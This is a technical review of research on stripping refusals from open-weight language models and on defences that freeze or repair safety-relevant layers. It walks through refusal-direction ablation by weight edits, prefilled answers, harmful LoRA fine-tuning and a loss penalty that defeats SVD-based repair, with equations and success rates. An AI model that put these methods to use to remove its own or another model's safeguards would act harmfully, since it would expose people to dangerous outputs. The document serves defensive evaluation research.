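Protecting only the middle layers, which recognise harmful requests, would probably have done little to stop the obedient-agent attack, because the attack left that recognition intact. Leong and colleagues suggest using the surviving signal to detect harmful requests even in an attacked model, by attaching probes to layers 14 to 16. This also helps only when a company hosts the model.

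Leong and colleagues' results seem to put the damage late in the network, while the gradients in *Targeted Vaccine* point to the early layers. Much of this disagreement could come from the methods. Leong and colleagues counted only each module's direct effect on the first word. If training changes layer 5 in a way that makes layer 31 produce a different output, this method attributes the effect to layer 31, even if layer 31's weights never changed. The gradient measure has the opposite bias, because it attributes to an early state everything that later layers do in response. Neither study froze the layers it identified and then retrained the model, so neither shows that an attack needs to change those layers.

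### Attention against MLP

Training one kind of module while holding the others fixed comes closer to showing which modules fine-tuning needs to change. Thinking Machines did this with LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the best learning rate for each set-up. Adapters on the attention matrices alone learned clearly less well than adapters on the MLPs alone. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the gap, since the attention adapters had 250 million and the MLP adapters 240 million. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones didn't help further. The company found the same ranking in a mixture-of-experts model, on a small dataset, and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores instead of example answers.

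It offers a possible explanation. In a short fine-tune, the effect of training on example j on the model's prediction for example i depends roughly on

K(i, j) = g_i · g_j,

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct token in example i. This product adds up contributions from every trainable weight, so the modules with the most weights usually dominate it. In most models, including gpt-oss-120b, those are the MLPs.

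If harmful training behaves in the same way, freezing the attention blocks would barely hinder an attacker. Freezing every MLP would slow the attacker down, but it would mean protecting nearly the whole model, and slower learning may still be enough to remove refusals.

This ranking doesn't always hold. Thinking Machines notes that an earlier study, QLoRA, found some benefit from training attention and MLPs together. Raschka writes that no module always has the biggest impact, and that the best choice depends on the task, the architecture and how many weights one can train. These comparisons concern ordinary training data. With harmful data, Hossain and colleagues found that LoRA did almost as much damage as full fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82 across 21 models, but they did not compare attention with MLPs.

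### How small the update can be

The smallest LoRA adapter has rank 1, meaning the change to each matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Adapting all the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes about 3 million trainable numbers, less than 0.04% of the model's size.

Figures cited by Thinking Machines suggest that the adapter has ample room for a harmful update. After long training, a network can store about 2 bits per weight, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. Memorising a text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token, so a hypothetical attack with 100 harmful answers of 300 tokens each would need at most about 30,000 bits, or 1/200 of the adapter's capacity. The model also doesn't have to memorise the answers to stop refusing. This is a rough estimate, because the storage figure comes from synthetic data and doesn't show how quickly an adapter learns, but the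 margin is large.

Attacks that learn from scores, like GRP-Obliteration, should need even less room. In the usual form of this training, the update for each answer is

G = S · A.

S depends on the answer itself. A, the "advantage", is how much better the answer scored than the average for the same prompt. Only A carries information about the scoring into the update. If A can take K values, each answer gives the model at most log₂K bits of this information, or about 2.3 bits for five values. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when models learned mathematics this way. It did not test harmful requests, but the argument doesn't depend on the subject.

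By the same reasoning, such an attack fails if every answer to a prompt gets the same score, because A is then always zero and the model learns nothing. It would therefore not work on a model that always refused in the same way, at least until the attacker weakened the model's refusals with a few written examples.

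## Removing refusal by direct edits to weights or activations

An attacker can stop a model from refusing without training it. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, which the attacker can remove with linear algebra. This attack needs examples of harmful requests but no harmful answers, so it takes fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### The refusal direction

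Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, they took the difference between the average state of the residual stream on harmful instructions and the average on harmless ones, then scaled it to length 1 to get the refusal direction r.

For a state x, the number rᵀx measures how far x lies along r. Refusal ablation subtracts that part and leaves the rest unchanged:

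x′ = x − r(rᵀx).

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations at every layer and token, the models answered many requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

An attacker can get the same result by editing weights. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, the edit is

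W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W.

The output of W′ has no component along r for any input. Arditi and colleagues applied this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which includes the embedding matrices and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. They also edited any output biases. Editing all these matrices and biases is equivalent to ablating r from the activations, because nothing can then add a component along r to the stream. The change to each matrix, −r(rᵀW), has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter.

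The edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The edited Llama-2 70B complied with only 4.4% when given its default system prompt but 62.9% without it, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave the prompt out. The edit hardly affected general knowledge. Llama-3 70B's MMLU score went from 79.9% to 79.8%, though its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 2.3 points. Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-weight model costs less than $5 in computing.

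### Several directions, or a cone

One direction is probably not the whole story. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They looked for vectors that stop refusal when removed, cause it when added, and have little effect on harmless prompts when removed. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such vectors, with up to five dimensions. A cone here contains every combination

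λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. Not every direction in a cone works equally well, and the weakest ones get worse as dimensions are added.

Two perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one often weakened the other in later layers. They then searched for directions that didn't affect each other this way and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional direction they removed, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single average-based direction. This is decent evidence for more than one refusal mechanism.

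*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports larger gains. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the average-based direction gave an attack success rate of 65%, and removing five directions found by a newer method gave 96%. Removing random directions made no difference in the larger Qwen3 models but raised the success rate from 22% to 45% in the 1.7-billion-weight model, so part of the effect in very small models may just be damage to the model.

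*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. But adding any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Extra refusal directions do little by themselves to help a provider. If the columns of R are k perpendicular unit vectors, the edit becomes W′ = (I − RRᵀ)W, which changes W by a matrix of rank at most k. Removing five directions from a 4,096-dimensional residual stream removes only about 0.1% of its dimensions.

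### How much survives when some writers are protected

Suppose now that the attacker can edit only some of the matrices that write to the stream. Because the stream is a sum of outputs, its component along r is also a sum. Let o_w be the output of writer w, and let c_w = rᵀo_w be what it contributes. Then

rᵀx = Σ c_w, over all writers.

Editing the editable writers sets their contributions to zero, which leaves

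rᵀx′ = Σ c′_w, over the protected writers only.

The prime on c′_w is there because a protected writer's input may change even though its weights stay the same. If we ignore that for now, the share of the signal that survives is the protected writers' total contribution divided by the total contribution of all writers.

Suppose five writers contribute 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 5. The provider protects the third and fourth writers. If an attacker edits the other three so that they contribute nothing, the total falls from 10 to 6 and the model still refuses.

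The changed inputs can matter, though. Say that the fourth writer's output is proportional to the signal it receives from the first three. It used to receive 7 and now receives 4, so it contributes about 1.1 instead of 2. The total falls to 5.1, barely enough for a refusal. The error can also go the other way. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that later layers sometimes compensate for an ablated part, which he gives as one reason a model might keep refusing after an edit. (He also points out that in models that normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream, part of the removed direction can get back in.)

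The attacker can also make the fifth writer cancel the others' signal instead of just deleting its contribution. If it contributes −5 or less instead of 1, the total falls to about zero, even though the protected writers still produce their signal.

### Why protected writers are not enough

The signal has no effect until some later part of the model reads it. The matrices that read from the stream include the query, key and value projections in the attention blocks, the first matrix in each MLP, and the unembedding. For a reader V, the attacker can make the mirror-image edit:

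V′ = V(I − rrᵀ), so that V′x = V(x − r(rᵀx)).

In the example, the protected writers leave 6 units of signal in the stream, but the edited reader's output is the same as if there were none. Protecting all five writers would not change that output.

A provider could respond by protecting some readers too. A protected reader might convert the refusal signal into another signal, such as a higher score for the word "Sorry". But it writes this new signal back into the stream, and the attacker can remove it at the next editable reader. The attacker can repeat this after each protected reader, as long as something editable comes after it.

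Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured how late in a model's layers an attacker can intervene. Their unmodified models refused 92% to 99% of harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction at every layer cut this to between 2% and 6%, while ablating a random direction changed nothing. They then ablated the refusal direction only from a chosen layer to the end. Refusal disappeared whichever starting layer they tried, even when they ablated the last layer alone. In that case the earlier layers had run normally, and the refusal signal was still present right before the output.

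This result counts against any scheme that protects a band of middle layers. However, Lee and colleagues detected refusals by their wording, which weakens the evidence. Across the whole study, the refusal check conflicted with a separate harmfulness classifier on about a tenth of the answers, and 92% of those answers contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe. Very little computation follows a last-layer edit, so the edit may sometimes remove the words "I cannot" without producing a useful harmful answer.

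### Users who control the activations

Anyone running a downloaded model also controls the code that executes it, so they can subtract the refusal direction r from the residual stream between any two layers without changing any weights. Integrity protection doesn't prevent this, because signed or tamper-proof weights would pass every check while the model answered harmful requests.

Prefilling an answer is even simpler, since the user just writes the first few words of a compliant reply and the model continues from there. This often gets past refusal because models tend to refuse in their opening words. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that safeguard tests should cover these methods because people who host their own models may never need to edit weights. It tests three models, including one with a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning self-destructive. Combining prefilled answers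 with malicious system prompts substantially raised the rate of harmful responses, as did refusal ablation.

Confidentiality protection would help here, but how much depends on which layers the provider hides. The user could edit the stream only where it enters and leaves the hidden layers. Hiding a middle band would probably achieve little, since measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal is still present when the stream leaves the band. Hiding the last layers together with the unembedding would prevent the user from editing the stream after the hidden layers. The user could still ablate the refusal direction before the stream enters them, and the outcome would then depend on whether the hidden layers could rebuild a refusal from whatever else the stream contains. Hiding layers would not stop prefilling if the hidden part accepted any text as the start of an answer.

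### Safeguards built against fine-tuning

Most published safeguards for open-weight models try to resist harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. SEAM arranges the weights so that training on harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. Neither was designed to stop attacks that involve no training, such as direct edits to weights or activations.

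Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried both safeguards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used one fixed prefilled opening, refusal ablation, and the two together. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilled answer | Ablation | Both |
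|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

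SEAM offered almost no protection against ablation. Prefilling alone had little effect on these 8-billion-weight models but more on smaller ones. On a 3-billion-weight Llama defended with SEAM, the attack success rate was 20% with prefilling alone, 41% with ablation alone and 80% with both.

TAR resisted ablation better, but it scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Its resistance also varied a lot between experiments. In another comparison by Kuo and colleagues with a different set-up, ablation succeeded against TAR 83% of the time on BeaverTails, rather than 26%. Across the five fine-tuning safeguards in that comparison, ablation succeeded between 79% and 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the model without any of them.

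In the ablation, each edited version of the model differed from the original only in the attention and MLP output matrices of a single layer, which hold less than 1% of the weights. There were 96 versions (32 layers, each at three strengths), and an attack on a prompt counted as successful if any version gave a harmful answer. This overstates how often a single edited model gives harmful answers. With one version chosen on separate prompts, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. Using five chosen versions raised the HarmBench rate to 90%.

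On average, 20 versions picked at random achieved 60% of the success of the full 96. A provider who protected three quarters of the layers would leave the attacker with 24 versions. The comparison is rough, because the provider would presumably protect the layers most useful to the attacker rather than random ones, but it suggests that the attack can work through many different layers.

### Training that spreads refusal out

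One defense is to train models so that refusal depends less on any single direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to remove because refusals are short and formulaic. ("Abliteration" is a common name for refusal ablation, especially when done by editing weights.) They fine-tuned three small models on longer refusals that gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined the request and explained why. After ablation, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the ordinary versions.

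The longer refusals lowered MMLU scores by about a point before any attack. Ablation then lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 46.4% to 41.8%, a larger drop than usual, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with general ability. A defender would want this, because removing refusal also makes the model less useful to the attacker. But the attack removed one direction at a time, and an adaptive attacker would try removing several at once.

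*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation for why the wording of training refusals affects ablation. In a small OLMo 2 model, training on refusals that all begin alike pushed the weights in a few similar directions, and the resulting refusal signal was equally concentrated. More varied openings spread the signal out and made ablation less effective.

Other methods simulate the attack during training. Kuo and colleagues' ART repeatedly ablates the model and trains it to be less able to produce harmful answers while ablated. On a 1-billion-weight Gemma model, this cut ablation's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut ablation's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning attacks as effective as before. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an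 average success rate of 2.5% under ablation for its method, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for other defences. Those figures cover only ablation, and a model that resists ablation may not resist training. Hossain and colleagues tested one model, ReFAT, that had been trained against simulated refusal ablation, and at least one attack succeeded against it, as with every other model they tested.

Another defense misleads the attacker about where the refusal direction is. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) repurposes MLP neurons that contribute little to the model. On harmful prompts, these neurons write a large signal perpendicular to the real refusal direction, so an attacker who compares averages finds and removes the decoy instead. Young cites a test in which decoys reduced an attack's success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 89% to 18%. The few neurons involved would be natural candidates for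 protection in a partially protected release. But an attacker who knew about the decoy could look for the real direction by gradient descent, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, which doesn't require comparing averages.

Changes to pretraining may also help. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) finds that models that only learned to refuse are the most fragile under ablation, and that combining filtering, rephrasing and tagging of the pretraining data makes models partly robust to it.

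There is little sign so far that ordinary releases have become reliably harder to attack. Young tested five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families on 972 harmful prompts. After direction-based ablation, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it, and only the increase for OLMo was clearly larger than the variation between runs. He also tested ARA, which adjusts chosen matrices until their outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones. With ARA, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 26 points below the older model's to 34 points above it. ARA does not use a refusal direction, so spreading refusal over more directions may not hinder this kind of attack much.

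## What happens when safety-critical weights are frozen

Customers of a fine-tuning service can't ablate refusal directly or unfreeze weights the provider has frozen. But they can train the remaining weights on their own examples, and several groups have tested whether models continue to refuse after this training.

### Freezing single weights

Wei and colleagues, who had stopped most refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat by zeroing less than 3% of its weights, also tried freezing the weights that ranked highest for refusal. They then fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, and counted how many harmful requests the model failed to refuse:

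| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50 or 100 examples, freezing the safety-critical weights made almost no difference. With ten examples, freezing more weights gradually lowered the failure rate, but it fell below a third only when they froze two thirds of the model. That is more than twenty times the share of weights whose removal had broken refusal. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

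The table probably overstates how harmful the model became. The training data contained no harmful examples, and any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a failure. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found only 16% of answers harmful after a full pass through Alpaca. The comparison also has no run with the same number of randomly chosen weights frozen, so the improvement at ten examples may have come from training fewer weights rather than from protecting the right ones.

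### Freezing a band of layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes a coarser method called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which freezes the whole band of middle layers that the paper identifies with refusal. Each training step applies the usual update,

W_l ← W_l − η ∂L/∂W_l,

only to layers l outside the band (η is the learning rate). Compared with full fine-tuning, the method preserved much more of the models' safety, kept task performance at about the same level and needed less computing.

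Accounts differ on how demanding these tests were. Baek's seminar summary of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* lists four kinds of training data: normal, "implicit", backdoor (which teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger) and harmful. Baek also notes that the tests covered few models and relied on a proprietary dataset of 721 items. Lee and colleagues say the evaluation used only backdoor and ordinary instruction data. Neither account mentions an attacker who knew which layers the provider had frozen.

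Other groups have had similar success with ordinary tasks. According to NC State News, Li and Kim found that freezing certain safety-critical components let a model keep its safeguards while it adapted to new tasks. Zhao and colleagues preserve refusals during later fine-tuning by separating safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons that support the model's general abilities. These results are encouraging for a fine-tuning service whose customers aren't trying to remove refusal, but they don't show what a determined attacker would recover.

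### Finding the layer where refusal comes back

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing against deliberately harmful training. They attacked six chat models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B (both built on Llama 3.1), OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 5 to 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers, using three random seeds for each number of examples. At 100 examples, the refusal rate fell from over 90% to 6% or less in every model.

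A simple classifier was trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the original model's internal states. It usually ranked the harmful prompts higher in the attacked models too, and in most cases it did better than a classifier that saw only the words. This is limited evidence that a safeguard survived, because three base models that had never had safety training separated the prompts almost as well. Most of this ability therefore seems to come from pretraining.

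To find where the attack had interfered with refusal, Lee and colleagues used a method they call "lockstep patching". They ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the attacked model's entire internal state with the original's, first for the prompt and then for each new token of the answer. The attacked model's later layers then finished the computation. If the model refused again, those layers could still produce a refusal from an undamaged state, even though the attack had changed them too.

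Refusal came back abruptly rather than a little at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B after 100 harmful examples, patching layer 12 restored refusal to at most 5%, patching layer 15 restored it to between 77% and 91%, and patching layer 18 restored it to at least 90%. (The layers count from 0 to 31.) Writing r(ℓ) for the refusal rate after patching layer ℓ, the transition depth is

ℓ* = the first measured layer where r(ℓ) ≥ ½ r(last layer).

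It was about halfway through the network in the Llama, Tulu and OLMo models, 65% of the way through in Qwen and 81% in Yi. Patching in states from a harmless prompt never restored more than 10% refusal in Llama, so the patch wasn't simply triggering a stock refusal by disrupting the model.

### Refusal disappears anyway

The patching results suggest freezing every layer up to the transition depth as a defence. Lee and colleagues did this and repeated the attack on the remaining layers. They also ran a control that froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network, to separate the benefit of protecting the right layers from the benefit of giving the attacker fewer weights.

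The table shows the range of results over three seeds with 100 harmful examples. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that a separate model, Llama-Guard, judged unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe with freeze | Unsafe with matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
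| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The freeze had no measured benefit for refusal, even in Yi, where it covered five sixths of the layers. The results for unsafe rates were better, especially in OLMo-2-13B.

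Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with the same 18 layers frozen also left refusal at 0% to 1%, so LoRA wasn't the reason for the failure. Lee and colleagues then froze the bands of layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had published for four other models, using full fine-tuning as that paper does. Refusal fell from more than 92% before the attack to between 0% and 19% after it. Gemma-2B did best, with freezing the band raising refusal after the attack from 1–9% to 12–19%. Freezing an equally wide band elsewhere in the model gave 4–15%, so the choice of band hardly mattered.

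The matched control in the full fine-tuning experiment also shows that hindering training is not enough to preserve refusals. With its upper 18 layers frozen, Llama-3.1-8B learned the attack data much less thoroughly, ending with a training loss of about 0.4 instead of 0.15. It still stopped refusing, and Llama-Guard judged at least 96% of its answers unsafe.

Lee and colleagues call their attack adaptive because the attacker knows which layers the provider has frozen. But the attack makes little use of that knowledge, since ordinary training on the remaining layers is enough. An attacker who chose the examples and training settings with the frozen layers in mind might recover more harmful behaviour.

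### How the damage moved

When Lee and colleagues patched the restricted Llama model, refusal no longer came back at layer 15. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, patching layers 18, 21 or 24 restored almost none of it, and refusal came back only at layer 27 or 28.

The transition had to move above the frozen layers, because those layers are identical in the original and attacked models and patching them has no effect. The lowest it could have been was layer 18, but it was about ten layers higher. The researchers also varied how many layers they froze. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15, and freezing layers 0 to 11 moved it to layer 18 in two of three runs. Once the freeze covered layer 15, the transition moved to the top of the network, reaching layer 29 or later with layers 0 to 23 frozen.

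A patch in the opposite direction supports this interpretation. Lee and colleagues took states from the restricted attacked model and put them into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, the refusal rate fell from at least 93% to zero. States from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the rate at 70% or more.

The unrestricted attack also changed the upper layers, but the model refused again when given an undamaged state at layer 15, so those changes alone didn't prevent refusal. With the lower layers frozen, training changed the upper layers in a way that did prevent refusal. As the frozen region grew, the total size of the update fell to 55% of the unrestricted attack's, while the average change to each trainable matrix grew by 57%. The attacker changed fewer weights by larger amounts, much as freezing b in the toy example means that a must make the entire change.

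The evidence for relocation is much stronger for Llama than for the other five models, where the transition after the freeze was only two to four layers above the frozen region (four to nine in Qwen). In OLMo-2-7B, the transition was at layer 18 after the freeze and anywhere from 15 to 18 before it, so in some runs the damage may hardly have moved. The freeze failed regardless of where the damage ended up, because refusal disappeared in all six models.

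### How few open layers an attacker needs

A provider might respond by freezing nearly all the weights. Lee and colleagues tried this, leaving only the first four or the last four layers editable.

Training the first four layers was enough to cut refusal to 32% or less in every model, and Llama-Guard classified 50% to 95% of the answers as unsafe. This is a problem for methods like SPPFT that protect a band of middle layers, because all the published bands leave the first four editable. An attacker can therefore alter the input to the protected layers without changing the layers themselves.

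The last four layers were less useful to the attacker. Training them removed most refusals in five models, but OLMo-2-13B still refused 57% to 69% of harmful requests. At most 28% of the answers from Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen were actually unsafe, compared with 70% to 75% of those from Llama.

The two OLMo models also held up best when the researchers left only one or two layers open at the end of the network:

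| Model | Last two layers open: refusal | Last two: unsafe | Last layer open: refusal | Last layer: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 33–50% | 10–17% | 66–73% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71–78% | 0–1% | 90–96% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 63–71% | 0–3% | 45–62% |

Leaving only the last layer open protected OLMo-2-13B against this attack. With the first two layers open instead, the model refused at most 3% of harmful requests and gave unsafe answers to at least 73%, so the defence didn't work simply because the attacker had too few weights to edit. Lee and colleagues don't establish why the OLMo models differ from the others, so a provider couldn't assume that a new model would behave like the OLMo models.

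The most extreme result came from Llama-3.1-8B. With 31 of its 32 layers frozen and only the first trained, it refused 1% to 3% of harmful requests, and 88% to 95% of its answers were unsafe. The study's standard adapters change only the attention projections, so training one Llama layer involves about 426,000 trainable parameters, equal to 0.005% of the model's size. Protecting almost all of a model can therefore leave nearly the full recovery bound in place if the attacker can still train the wrong layer.

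### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A model can also reply harmlessly without a standard refusal, and freezing makes such replies more common. Lee and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if its first 400 characters contain a phrase such as "I cannot" and the text is reasonably fluent.

Across the six models, 7% of answers after the unrestricted attack contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama-Guard. With the layers frozen, the share was 30%, or 535 of 1,800 answers. Those 535 answers had a median length of 55 words, only one was degenerate text, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked to write a program that steals a company's data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical. The refusal test scores that answer the same as working code, even though it is useless to an attacker.

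Of 300 answers from each model, 161 from OLMo-2-13B were harmless without being refusals, compared with only 27 from Llama-3.1-8B. The near-zero refusal rate therefore seriously understates what the freeze achieved in OLMo-2-13B, while in Llama the refusal rate is close to the share of harmless answers.

The recovery bound concerns harmful output, so the unsafe rate is the more relevant of the two. It is an imperfect measure of harm, because an answer that Llama-Guard labels unsafe may contain instructions that don't work. Still, unsafe rates of 49% or more in five of the six models are far too high for a provider to call the safeguard intact, and an attacker can usually rephrase the question and try again.

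### Small doses and mixed data

Freezing was much more effective when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. Five such examples cut refusal to 5% or less in an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, about as many as before the attack. The matched control refused only 16% to 24%, so the choice of layers mattered with this few examples. The protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

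The limit differs between models. In OLMo-2-7B, freezing kept refusal at 95% to 98% after 25 examples. At the same dose it kept 21% to 52% in Tulu and 33% to 60% in Qwen. Yi refused at least 85% after ten examples, but the matched control did nearly as well, which means that freezing helped without showing that these particular layers were special. (OLMo-2-13B resisted five and ten examples without any freezing, so it couldn't provide a test.)

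A customer's data would normally be mostly legitimate, so Lee and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples in which only some were harmful:

| Harmful share | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

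The model still learned the legitimate task with its lower layers frozen, as measured by the average negative log-likelihood of good answers it hadn't seen, where lower is better. When 5% of the data was harmful, this loss fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the freeze, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 without it. That difference seems small, given that the freeze kept most refusals.

It is less clear whether the limit is a percentage or a number of harmful examples. Every mixture had 100 examples, so 5% always meant five harmful ones, and the freeze had also withstood five harmful examples with no other data mixed in. A customer who uploads 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, would train the model on 500 harmful ones. The legitimate data might dilute their effect, but when *Targeted Vaccine* tested attacks that mixed harmful and legitimate data, the number of unsafe answers still rose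 steeply with the harmful share. Freezing may offer much less protection for large datasets than "safe at 5%" suggests.

### Repairing the update after training

A provider that holds both the original and the fine-tuned model can also try to remove the harmful part of the change. Any update ΔW to a weight matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the sizes σ in decreasing order. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest pieces from each matrix, and refusal returned to between 76% and 100% in the four models they tested. Removing two random pieces never brought it above 26%.

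This worked best after short training on the attention matrices alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapting the MLPs as well reduced the repaired model's refusals to 74% of the original rate, and training for eight passes instead of three reduced them to 35%. An attacker can defeat the repair entirely by adding a penalty to the training loss,

λ Σ σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), summed over the adapted matrices,

which discourages any one piece from dominating. The harmful change then spreads over all 16 pieces that the adapter allows, and removing two of them restores nothing.

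This last attack matters more for people who train their own adapters than for customers of a fine-tuning service, who choose the data but usually not the loss. For a service, the results on mixed data are better than those for freezing. Removing the four largest pieces restored refusal to at least 98% when 5%, 15% or 35% of the data was harmful. It is hard to judge how much of the benefit of fine-tuning the customer loses. When the researchers removed only as many pieces as needed to restore refusal, the models kept 98% of their gain in predicting good answers, but only 28% of their gain in how closely their own answers matched the good ones.

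### Five checks for a defence based on localisation

Lee and colleagues derive five checks from these failures. Two of them are that the evaluator should tell the attacker about the defence, and should report the range of amounts of harmful data the defence withstands instead of a single result. By that standard, the Llama freeze defends against five harmful examples but not a hundred.

The evaluator should also test the model on harmless requests. When the researchers tried to repair Qwen by adding the refusal direction back into its activations, the model refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of plainly harmless ones. A fourth check is to compare the repair with a matched control. One repair, modelled on a published defence called Safe LoRA, restored refusal after both adaptive attacks, but shrinking the update by the same amount also restored it.

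Finally, the provider needs a measurable warning that the defence has failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector that flagged unusually spread-out updates. At a threshold that flagged 4% of harmless fine-tunes, it caught only 3 of the 14 attacks on Llama that the two-piece repair had failed to fix. Most of the attacks it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes whose updates looked normal.

These checks would have exposed most of the weaknesses in the earlier freezing results. They don't test whether the attacked model remains capable, which the recovery bound also requires.

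### What a fine-tuning service gains

The case for freezing is strongest when a customer includes a few harmful examples by accident. The provider can enforce the freeze, the customer still gets a useful model, and nobody has to identify the bad examples first. Such accidents are plausible even with popular datasets. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked the examples in Alpaca by how much each seemed likely to weaken refusal. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the worst 1,000 raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%.

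That dataset consists of ordinary instructions, though, and Lee and colleagues' low-dose results concern openly harmful examples. Wei and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that freezing also protects against ordinary data that happens to weaken refusal. But they froze scattered weights rather than whole layers, and they used an older model, so the question remains open.

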